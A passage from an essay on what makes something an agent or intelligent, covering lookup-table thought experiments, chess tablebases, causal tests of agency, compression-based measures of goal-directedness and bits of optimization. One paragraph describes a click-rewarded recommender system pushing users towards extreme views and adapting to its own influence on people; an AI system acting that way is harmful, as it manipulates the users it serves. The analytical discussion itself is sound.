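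So he claims that the machine doesn't think, whatever its origin, because of how it works inside. He separately claims that its history explains why its replies are good. If people wrote the conversations, their thinking explains the quality of the replies, but if the conversations arose by accident, nobody's thinking does.

How much Block's example troubles someone who judges by behaviour depends on what they mean by "intelligence". Legg and Hutter mean success, so they would score the machine by its replies. The example succeeds against the view that sensible conversation proves thought, but it doesn't show that the machine is any less capable at conversation, because it depends on the machine conversing well.

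### Where the table came from

Block could stipulate that his machine exists. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how such a machine would come to exist. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table" and GAZP for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves just like a person but isn't conscious. The essay is about consciousness, but its method also works for intelligence.

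The method is to look for the source of an improbability. Nearly all possible tables contain gibberish, so a table that answers like a particular human is extremely unlikely to arise by chance and needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is that somebody ran a detailed model of a human brain on every possible input and recorded the outputs. Yudkowsky compares a table made this way to a mobile phone. Words about consciousness come out of a phone because a conscious person is on the line, and the table works the same way with a delay.

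A defender of zombies can say that the table was generated at random. Yudkowsky answers that this amounts to picking the one that talks like a human from an immense bin of all possible tables. If something picked it because it talks like a human, the consciousness was probably in whatever did the picking. If the defender insists that the right table was picked by pure luck, Yudkowsky attributes the improbability to the philosopher who wrote that luck into the story. He concedes that if it really happened by pure chance, the table wouldn't be conscious, in his opinion.

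This is a good way to find out where an artifact's fit to its task came from, but it is less useful for locating the skill now. The essay borrows a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, in which they traced everything that moves back to the sun: a toy runs because of its spring, a boy wound the spring, the boy ate food, and the food grew in sunlight. Each step is true, but once the toy is wound, it runs without sunlight.

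### Garrabrant's conjecture

Scott Garrabrant, who has worked on the theory of agents at MIRI, turned the same line of thought into a conjecture. If a program behaves like an agent, he conjectures, there must be an agent-like architecture in at least one of three places: the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to somebody's attention. He suggests that an agent-like architecture might be something that has a goal and a model of the world, and searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

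A giant lookup table contains no goal, model or search, so it would refute the conjecture if the conjecture mentioned only the program. But the conjecture also mentions causal history, and perhaps the only realistic way to fill in such a table is to run something agent-like on every input and save what it does.

But a simple process with nothing agent-like in it can make the table by making every other possible table as well. A maze with three junctions, each with a left or right turn, has eight possible lists of turns. A tiny program can print all of them, from left-left-left to right-right-right, and one of them leads to the exit. The program contains no map of the maze, no desire to leave it and no search for a way out, and its history need not contain any of these either. The same method works in principle for tables of any size.

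This is why the conjecture also includes the process that brought the program to our attention. The correct list is useless on a sheet with seven wrong ones until someone picks it out. Picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no answers (three bits of selection), which someone supplies by walking the maze or studying a map. If a friend does this and hands over only the correct list, the printing program seems to be the source of knowledge that the friend supplied.

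A person who picks a list at random will leave this maze one time in eight, so the conjecture can hold only with high probability. For a table covering any sizeable range of situations, the chance of succeeding by luck is negligible.

Much of the Sphex wasp's behaviour at her burrow seems to be a stored response to a stored cue, though it looks like the planning of a careful parent. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. When the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. She did this about forty times in a row. At another site the wasps soon stopped inspecting and dragged the cricket straight in, so the species is less rigid than the usual story suggests.

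If an agent-like search lies behind the wasp's routine, evolution is a natural candidate. Over many generations, wasps with slightly different routines dug real burrows, and those whose routines worked left more offspring. Someone replying to the conjecture suggested that the wasp may be part of an extended agent whose model of the world was the world itself, or the parts of it where the ancestral wasps lived. Garrabrant answered that he wanted his definition to be broad enough to include evolution, but thought that evolution alone might not produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour unless it built another optimizer inside the animal.

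Broader definitions make the conjecture easier to prove but less informative. If any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search, and anything that carries information about the world counts as a model, then every reliable success has some search and some model behind it. Defining agent-like behaviour narrowly, as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, would make the conjecture true by definition, and so uninformative. Garrabrant mostly thinks the terms can't be defined in a way that makes the claim true, useful and faithful to the spirit of the original.

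Even a proof that agent-like behavior requires an agent somewhere would leave a practical problem open. Someone who saw a robot behaving like an agent would know that there was an agent in the robot, in its past or in the way it was chosen, but not which of the three. The difference matters because only an agent in the robot itself will make new plans when circumstances change.

### How large a table would have to be

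Philosophers can ignore the size of these tables, but an engineer trying to build one could not. Suppose each input is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each of the 100 places then has 50,000 possibilities, so the table needs 50,000^100 entries, or about 10^470. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even with one atom per entry, there would be too few atoms for inputs longer than 17 tokens.

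Other estimates also make the table far too large to build. *GAZP vs. GLUT* considers conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, and counts 850²⁰⁰ of them, or 7.6 × 10^585. Block considers an objection that puts the number of hour-long conversations at 10^1500. He replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. One imaginable machine that converses sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as sensible conversation.

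That is a fair reply about the meaning of a word, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what is inside an actual machine. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Some of Block's critics wanted to add this to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially. Block rightly points out that this concedes his point that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies. But the addition also explains why a sensible conversation is good evidence of thought in practice, since nobody can store all the replies a lookup table would need.

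*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a blog post on the theory of agents, describes a test for whether a program is a lookup table. Suppose a sealed box takes in text and gives the right answers, and we know only how long its program is. A lookup table has to contain every question it has answered correctly, along with the answer, so its minimum length grows with each new question, while a program that calculates the answers can stay the same length. Once that minimum exceeds the length of the box's program, the program can't be a lookup table.

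The minimum allows for compression, in which strings that occur often get short codes. With N tested questions, the table has 2N cells, one for each question and one for each answer. In the best possible code, a string that fills n cells has a code log₂(2N/n) bits long. If every string is different, n is always 1 and the table needs at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits.

For example, 512 tests give 1,024 cells at 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits. If the program in the box is 10,000 bits long and gets all 512 right, it isn't a table. The result is weaker if the answers repeat. If half were "yes" and half "no", each answer would take only 2 bits and the table could be as short as 6,144 bits, so the same tests wouldn't rule out a table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* therefore recommends asking questions with varied answers.

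The test works only when the box handles far more inputs than its program has room to store. If it handles only a few, a table may well be the shortest program. A very large program needs many tests. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the minimum would exceed the model's size only after roughly 200 billion tests with no repeated strings. It's easier to argue from the number of possible inputs, which is 10^470. If the model would respond sensibly to even a tiny fraction of them, it isn't looking up whole replies.

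Even a program shown not to be a pure table may be calculating a different function that happens to agree on the inputs tested, or calculating a little and looking up the rest. The discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* includes the example of a program that squares the last digit of any whole number. It could find the digit by arithmetic and then look up the square in a list of ten. The program works for infinitely many numbers, so it can't be a table of them, but one of its two steps is a table lookup. Much real software mixes calculation and lookup in this way, and neural networks that play strong chess without search are even harder to classify.

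### Chess endgames

A chess endgame tablebase is a real lookup table with perfect answers. It lists every position with a small number of pieces and records whether the player to move wins, loses or draws with best play on both sides. The largest complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

A program builds a tablebase backwards from checkmate. Suppose the white king is on g6, the white queen on g7 and the black king on h8, with Black to move. This is checkmate, so the program labels it as lost for Black. If the queen is on e7 instead, with White to move, the queen can go to g7 and give that checkmate, so White wins. If the black king is on g8, with the queen still on e7 and Black to move, the king's only legal move is to h8. That leads to the previous position, which White wins, so Black is lost here too.

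A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies this rule repeatedly until a complete pass adds no new labels. Any position still unlabelled is a draw. The program needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of time and memory, without any estimates of things like the value of a queen or the safety of a king.

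The Syzygy tablebases, which many chess programs use, cover about 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces in about 18 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position. They can be so small because positions that are close together often have the same result, which compresses well, and because the files don't store the positions. Instead, the program calculates where in the file a position's result should be and reads it.

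This makes chess tablebases a difficult case for *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, which defines a lookup table as something that stores a representation of every input and every output. For 424 trillion distinct inputs, its formula gives a minimum size of more than 2,600 terabytes. The most famous lookup table in chess takes up only 18 terabytes, so the test would not classify it as a lookup table. A reader of the post raised a similar worry about programs that convert an input into an address, and the author agreed that excluding tables everywhere in a program requires counting the different outputs instead. A tablebase has very few different outputs, so that version of the test would exclude almost nothing.

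In the positions it covers, a tablebase never misses a win or loses a drawn position. Some of its wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence, far beyond what any human could plan. But a seven-piece tablebase contains no answers for positions with eight pieces. The method cannot extend to the whole game, because chess has something like 10⁴⁴ possible positions and no computer could store them all, even at a third of a bit each.

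Block's account of stored answers doesn't fit the tablebase very well. People thought of every reply in his machine, so the cleverness in its table is theirs, whereas nobody thought of the entries in a tablebase. Chess players used to believe that two bishops can't generally beat a lone knight, but Ken Thompson's computed tables showed in the 1980s that they usually can. Thompson contributed the method but not the answer, which he had to learn from the output like everyone else.

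The process that filled the table didn't think either. It applied one rule trillions of times. It still fits Garrabrant's conjecture fairly well, since it had a goal (checkmate), a perfect model (the rules) and something close to a search. The ingenuity came from the people who thought of working backwards, but the chess knowledge came from the calculation.

### The product and the process

François Chollet's definition of intelligence excludes lookup tables. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is only the product of intelligence, which lies in the process of acquiring the skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into skill at new tasks, with more credit for tasks less like those it has met before.

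If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though they now play equally well. A tablebase plays the endings it covers better than either of them, but it has no intelligence by this measure, because it learned nothing itself and its makers supplied all its answers.

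Chollet argues that a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a chosen task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that this skill is little evidence of how the system will cope with a different task. People take chess skill in a human as a sign of intelligence because humans have to use their general intelligence to learn chess, but a machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Chollet therefore pays special attention to how a system handles situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered, to try to separate what the system can do from what the developer foresaw.

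By Chollet's definition, Samuel's program had some intelligence during its eight or ten hours of play because it was acquiring skill, although Samuel's list of features gave it a good start. If Samuel had then switched off the learning and kept the final weights, the program would have become a frozen policy, one that no longer changes, and would have had no intelligence by that definition. It would still have beaten Samuel, choosing the same moves as it did before he switched off the learning.

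The main reply to Chollet is that stored skill works just as well after the process that produced it has stopped. If Thompson had deleted the program that filled his chess endgame tables, the tables would still have shown how to win with two bishops against a knight. Anyone who plays against a table or relies on one should care about what it contains, because the next move is the same whether the entries came from a genius, a long calculation or an accident.

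Chollet could accept all of this, because he is measuring something else, and his definition matters when the task changes. Suppose the chess authorities decide that stalemate, where a player has no legal move but isn't in check, is a win instead of a draw. Many endings with a king and pawn against a king would change from draws to wins. The tablebase would still list them as draws, and no amount of play would correct it. Someone with the program that built the tablebase could correct it by changing one line and running the program again, which someone with only the table couldn't do.

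## Tests for where goal-directedness lies

The change to the stalemate rule is an example of an experiment that works on almost anything. Someone changes what an action leads to, makes the change known and watches what behaves differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

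The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that agents act for reasons. A firm sets its price for a reason, which is to make the most profit. If its customers started to care more about price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. There is no such reason for the size of a rock that happens to fit a pipe. The rock may stop the water as well as any plug, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

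The definition also separates Otto, who can correct a wrong address, from his notebook, which can't.

### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues state the definition in terms of causal graphs. A causal graph has a dot for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while all the others stay fixed. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

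This graph doesn't show why the mouse chooses as it does, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. They give every variable a mechanism variable, which sets how the original variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the position is the 0.75, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. An arrow from the 0.9 to the policy means the mouse would follow a different policy if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

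If the mouse tries to go right, its total chance of getting the cheese is 0.70. It moves right and finds the cheese there with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slips left and finds the cheese there with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Suppose someone moves the cheese, so that the 0.9 becomes 0.1. A live mouse that knows about the change adapts by itself. It goes left and still succeeds with probability 0.70. A clockwork mouse built to go right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, unless its maker hears about the change and rebuilds it to go left, which restores the 0.70. The clockwork mouse therefore adapts only as part of a system that includes its maker.

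The ice matters in the same way. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time, it should aim away from the cheese, because it will usually slip towards it. If someone changes both the ice and the cheese, the two reversals cancel and going right is best again.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a pre-policy change, which happens before the agent settles on its policy, from a post-policy change, which happens too late for the agent to take it into account. If the mouse plays the game many times, a pre-policy change applies to every round, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier rounds. A post-policy change affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so even a very clever mouse goes right and succeeds only 30% of the time. An experimenter who made only post-policy changes would therefore never find an agent.

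The mouse's response to the change doesn't by itself show that it is after the cheese, because a mouse that runs towards the noise of someone moving the cheese would also switch to the left. Kenton and colleagues therefore check whether the response disappears when the mouse's choice no longer has any effect. If the ice sends the mouse left or right at random with equal probability, it gets the cheese half the time whatever it chooses. A mouse that is after the cheese then has no reason to care where the cheese is, but one that runs towards noises would still run left.

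A similar check separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If someone hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. With enough such experiments, the procedure can identify which variable is a decision and which is its goal.

### Thermostats and trained policies

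To apply the test to a thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with something that cools the room. An existing thermostat would switch on the cooling when the room got cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

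They reach the same verdict on most policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is fixed once training stops. They therefore count the training process as the agent, and generally don't count the trained policy as one. They regard the need to consider where a system came from as an insight, though it may seem inconvenient, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

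However, "the designers would have built it differently" can mean two things. It may mean that they would have done so if they had known about the change at the time, which is true even if they have all since died. Or it may mean that they would redesign the thermostat now, which requires them to be alive and paying attention. The first meaning explains why the thermostat suits an ordinary heater, but only a redesign now would help someone whose heater has just been replaced with a cooler.

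The verdict can also depend on which change the experimenter makes. Suppose a thermostat has an extra rule that reverses its switch if the room has moved away from the chosen temperature for ten minutes. It would cope with the cooler without any help from its designers, but not with having its sensor put in the fridge. Calling it simply "an agent" or "not an agent" hides the fact that it adapts to one change in what its actions lead to and not to another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a number instead of a yes or no. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, applies to a known goal, a family of possible goals or a set of variables that the system might be trying to affect.

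Recommender systems show why leaving out the creation process can be dangerous. A system rewarded for clicks may push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. This is meant to remove the incentive to change the user's mind, but Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it does depends on how developers built the model. If they trained it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the data, then the predictions and finally the policy that the system learns. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which someone who examined only the finished recommender would miss.

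### One agent or two

In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's aim is accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues write its score as the negative of its squared error.

Suppose the critic predicts 2 points for going left and 5 for going right. The actor goes right and gets 3, so the critic scores −(3 − 5)² = −4 and would have scored higher by predicting 3. If someone changes the environment so that going left earns 6, the critic will learn to predict this, and the actor will go left. But if the critic's predictions stayed fixed, the actor would keep going right however the environment changed.

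Their procedure finds two agents here, since the actor adapts to the critic's advice and the critic adapts to the environment. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's goal is accuracy. Neither has high reward as its own goal, but together they pursue it. If the graph leaves out the critic's advice and includes only the action, its effect and the reward, the procedure finds a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as correct descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

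They reject a third reasonable-looking graph, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just part of the machinery, because it implies that the system isn't trying to affect the environment or its reward, when it plainly is. So a system can have more than one correct description, but some descriptions are still wrong.

The procedure can also merge agents that most people would consider separate. If a robot helps a person and both have the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, even though only the person knows the goal at the start. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to fix it. It would matter to someone deciding whether to leave the robot alone in the house, but not to someone who only wanted to know whether the pair would get the washing-up done.

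This case breaks one of the assumptions behind the proof that the procedure recovers the right graph, namely that each agent's decisions affect its own goal and that no shared goal links separate agents. The proof also requires every agent to do as well as it can in every situation, including after each change, and to break ties the same way every time, so that it never switches policy for no reason. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of a goal. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on the ones before it in any way, and the agents must know about these changes.

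The assumption about doing as well as possible is the hardest to accept. A tired mouse might want the cheese but still go right out of habit, and so fail the test. Failure is therefore weak evidence that something has no goal, unless we know that it noticed the change and could work out what to do. Kenton and colleagues say that their procedure can find a decision under looser conditions, but that it may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

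Despite these limits, the causal test identifies which part of a system is the agent, which Flint's account of optimizing systems does not do. But the test requires experiments that change how the world works, and these are much easier to run in a computer simulation than in a city or a firm.

### A frozen model that reads its prompt

People usually run a large language model with its weights fixed, so it looks like the kind of trained policy that Kenton and colleagues don't count as an agent. But it also responds to its prompt. Suppose a prompt describes the mouse's game with the cheese usually on the right, and the model answers "right", but when another prompt says the cheese is now usually on the left, it answers "left". Its answer has changed without any change to its weights.

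Whether the policy has changed depends on what we mean by "policy". If it is the whole function from prompts to answers, it is the same as before, and the second prompt is just a different input, as a new position is to a chess program. But if the policy is the rule that the model will follow in the coming rounds, the news about the cheese has changed it.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language models, but their treatment of the mouse supports the second description. The mouse learns from earlier rounds and adjusts its rule. We could also describe the mouse as one unchanging function from everything it has experienced to its next move, and by that description it would never adapt either. So if learning across rounds makes the mouse an agent, a frozen model with the results of earlier rounds in its prompt should also count as one while those results stay there.

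This doesn't make every language model an agent in every use. The model adapts only to changes that show up in the prompt. If someone moves the cheese and the prompt includes neither that fact nor any results, the model will keep answering "right" and succeed 30% of the time. To count as an agent, it also has to respond for the right reason. A model that answers "left" just because the word has appeared would still do so when told that its choice has no effect, like the mouse that runs towards noises. A model that adapts when the cheese moves may also fail to adapt when one of its software tools starts working differently.

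By the same reasoning, a lookup table like Block's could pass the causal test. It could store a move for every possible record of earlier rounds, so it would answer "left" after records that show the cheese on the left. It would pass the other checks too if whoever filled it in had been careful. The test can therefore show that behaviour depends on its consequences, but not whether anything is working those consequences out at the time. In practice, a table small enough to build would cover only the changes that someone had thought of.

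### Goals as short descriptions

An older test doesn't require any experiments. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's make-up. From the design stance, we rely on how somebody designed it to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. A planet is easier to predict from the physical stance, while a dog near a sausage is easier to predict from the intentional stance.

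Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the first two stances into rival mathematical models of the same behaviour. A device model is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent model is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. They start with even odds between the two and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

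Here A is the probability that the agent models, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device models. In the most general version, each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the behaviour follows either from a goal that takes 20 bits to describe or from a mechanism that takes 30, the odds that the system is an agent are about 2¹⁰ to 1, or roughly a thousand to one.

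Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, since "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the network that proposes AlphaGo's moves, without the usual search. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. There is therefore a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it, even though it only reacts to the current board.

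So the two tests give different results for frozen policies. The Go network is an agent if the best short description of its play is a goal. If an agent has to adapt when the rules of Go change, the network isn't one, though its training process might be. It makes sense for an opponent to assume that the network's goal is to win, but the causal test is more useful to someone who plans to change the rules.

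In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its last move and what is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Some of the triangle's paths fit a device better, and others fit an agent better.

Their formulas can be worked by hand for a simple path. Suppose the triangle is already moving upwards and takes ten more steps up, towards a distant red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. If its goal is the red balloon and every rate of mistakes is equally likely beforehand, the chance of ten correct moves is 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, so A is about 1/44. A device faces the same situation ten times, with an empty square ahead and "up" as its last move. If all ways of dividing its moves among the four directions are equally likely beforehand,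 the chance that it goes up every time is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87%.

But a clockwork toy that can only roll forwards would take the same ten steps. Watching for longer might help, because the toy would roll past the balloon. It is quicker to move the balloon and see whether the triangle turns.

Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection. The compression test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is good by accident. Their example is again the rock in the pipe, but a rock that sits still also has a very short description as a device. A more convincing example would be a table of Go moves that came about by chance and happens to play well. "It wants to win" would describe its play briefly, but nothing in the table or its history would change if winning were defined differently.

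They also object that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. The mouse's choice between left and right takes one bit to state, and no description of a goal can be much shorter than that. The causal test still works, because even a mouse with only two options can switch between them.

Orseau and colleagues also face a technical difficulty in deciding whether to count computing time. If they ignore it, a device model can contain a short general planning program and run any goal through it. A device description is then never more than a fixed amount longer than an agent description, which limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get. If they count it, device descriptions are penalized for planning time while agent descriptions are not, so nearly everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalizing agent descriptions too, for example by counting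 the length of the goal twice. The result then depends partly on the penalties chosen, which fits the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that also uses description length but adds a condition about success. Roughly,

g = C(π′) − C(U) − B

- C(π′) is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well at the goal as the policy in question.
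- C(U) is the complexity of the goal.
- B is the cost of describing the beliefs about the world that make the policy look sensible.

The score uses whichever goal and beliefs make g largest. Suppose a goal takes 100 bits to state, the beliefs take another 50, and no policy under 1,000 bits does as well. Then g is at least 850. A rock's policy is so simple that subtracting the bits needed to state a goal leaves nothing. Giving the rock, or any other object, the goal of doing exactly what it does doesn't help, because stating that goal takes about as many bits as stating the policy itself.

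The measure applies to the policy as a function from histories to actions, so a lookup table and a program that plans would get the same score if they always did the same thing. A long table of random moves wouldn't score highly, because no short goal fits it. A chess tablebase does fit a short goal, but the program that built it is also short and plays just as well, so g is low for both. Kosoy regards the version of the measure that ignores computing time as a toy model, because a short program with unlimited time can pursue a goal extremely well. A version that counted the time would probably give the tablebase a much higher score, and it would give the same score to anything else that played the same moves.

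### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the graph includes, and illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory makes a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the procedure label the thermometer as the decision, while leaving out only the reading makes the thermometer the goal.

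None of these graphs is wrong, but the one without the blueprint is easy to misread. The label "decision" on the thermometer means that somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer, but a careless reader would wrongly take it to mean that the thermometer itself decides something.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses this result in a more general argument. It starts from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. It then argues that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment. The boundary around a person with a stick can include the stick or leave it out. The source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables, as in the thermometer example.

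Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such cases requires a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether talk of a goal is useful. Whether a policy counts as adaptive also depends on a choice. It seems adaptive because it gives different actions for different inputs, but it also seems fixed because it always gives the same action for the same input. The same ambiguity arises with the language model and its prompt.

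The paper's claim that attribution is relative is plausible, but it doesn't follow that the commitments are arbitrary, as the paper also claims. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Her speed has no value until someone picks a frame, but a person who wants to know when she'll reach the buffet car needs her speed relative to the carriage.

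As with the mousetrap and its absent maker, where to draw the boundary depends on the question being asked. The thermostat's designers affect whether next year's model will work with a cooler, but they can be left out when predicting whether the bedroom will be warm tonight. If two people agree on the question but draw different boundaries, they can compare their predictions, and one person's will usually be less accurate.

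The paper partly concedes this. It leaves open how to choose a frame and mentions usefulness for prediction or explanation as one possible principle. If that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary. (The paper also describes its argument as philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work.)

The question "Is it an agent?" is often too imprecise to settle where the boundary lies. This leaves some freedom in drawing it, and people may have reasons to prefer one answer. A company that doesn't want its product regulated as an agent could truthfully point out that the weights are frozen and leave out the prompt, the tools and next month's retraining. The remedy is to ask a narrower question, such as which changes the product will adapt to by itself while it is running.

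### The thermostat as a delegated system

A more recent scheme, from Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), sorts systems partly by whom they act for. To be an agent, a system must have a lasting aim, perceive its situation, weigh how much that situation matters, choose within limits and learn from the results. A system that completely lacks any one of these isn't an agent. Ferreira then considers whether the system has a mandate, which is an authorization to act on someone's behalf that the person can withdraw.

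A thermostat has a minimal mandate, because somebody chose the temperature. But it only compares the room's temperature with the chosen one and never weighs anything, so it fails the third requirement. Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system", not a delegated agent. Kenton and colleagues also deny that the thermostat alone is an agent, but for a different reason. They look to the designers, who would have built it differently, whereas Ferreira looks to the person who set the dial.

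The two approaches differ more clearly on chatbots. Ferreira classes a chatbot without lasting memory as a delegated system, because everything it weighs is in the current input. Under the causal test, the same chatbot could count as an agent within a single conversation if it adapted to new information about the consequences of its actions. An assistant with memory and tools narrowly qualifies as an agent in Ferreira's scheme. Its scores match the chatbot's except on weighing the situation, which is partial instead of absent.

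Ferreira recommends that scorers flag cases like this, where so much depends on one judgement. The scheme is still purely theoretical, and no experiments have tested whether different people would give the same scores.

The mandate is still a useful addition because it separates the power to stop a system from the ability to make it work. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the person who set the dial can take back the mandate by switching the thermostat off, but only someone who can rewire or redesign it can get the room warm again.

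## Dividing the credit in numbers

A warm bedroom depends on the thermostat, the people who designed it and the person who set it. Calculating how much each contributed requires a measure. One option is to estimate how unlikely the result would have been by chance. Another is to compare how often the job succeeds with and without each contributor.

### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky proposed a way of doing the first in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of everything that could have happened and a ranking of those outcomes from best to worst. We count the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and compare that with the total:

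optimization in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a door key has six cuts, each at one of five depths, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible keys. If only one of them opens the door, the right key embodies log₂(15,625), or about 13.9, bits of selection. The locksmith did all of that selecting by measuring the lock and choosing each depth to match. None of the 13.9 bits came from the key, since its shape stays the same even if someone tries it in a neighbour's door.

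The figure depends on what we count as success and on what we count as possible. If the lock is so worn that eight of the keys open it, the same key represents only 10.9 bits. If the manufacturer makes only 1,000 of the patterns, a perfect fit represents about 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, accounts for this dependence with a "default distribution", which can describe what we expect if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. If the locksmith does nothing, the key remains an uncut blank, so comparing the finished key with a random one already involves choosing a default.

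Under Yudkowsky's scheme, we can call an ordinary car "optimized" because of what people can do with it, though the car isn't optimizing anything. The same is true of the key. He also notes that the count depends on whose work we include. Deep Blue's programmers optimized once, while Deep Blue had to optimize again in every game.

In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences qualify, so success represents 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to write ten million binary digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more sequences qualify, so success represents fewer bits, even though this task takes a musician and the first takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see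 the short program immediately. Someone who had to try sequences at random, learning only whether each one passed, would find it harder than the song.

That is a reasonable defence of bits as a measure of how small a target somebody hit, but anyone who makes it accepts that bits don't measure how difficult or clever the feat was. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein could, without being any more intelligent. But Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many fields, not as bits in a single field, so knowing one password would count for very little.

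### How a machine can select more than its designer

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem amounts to "appropriate selection". Producing answers is easy, because any random process that runs long enough will produce all of them. A child who doodles for long enough will write a correct equation from trigonometry, but becomes a mathematician by no longer writing the incorrect ones.

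Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. This is close to Lovelace's claim about the Analytical Engine. Ashby answered by comparison with physical work. Medieval engineers knew that no machine gives out more work than somebody puts in, yet a man shovelling coal can drive a whole factory, because he uses a little energy to release a lot from the coal.

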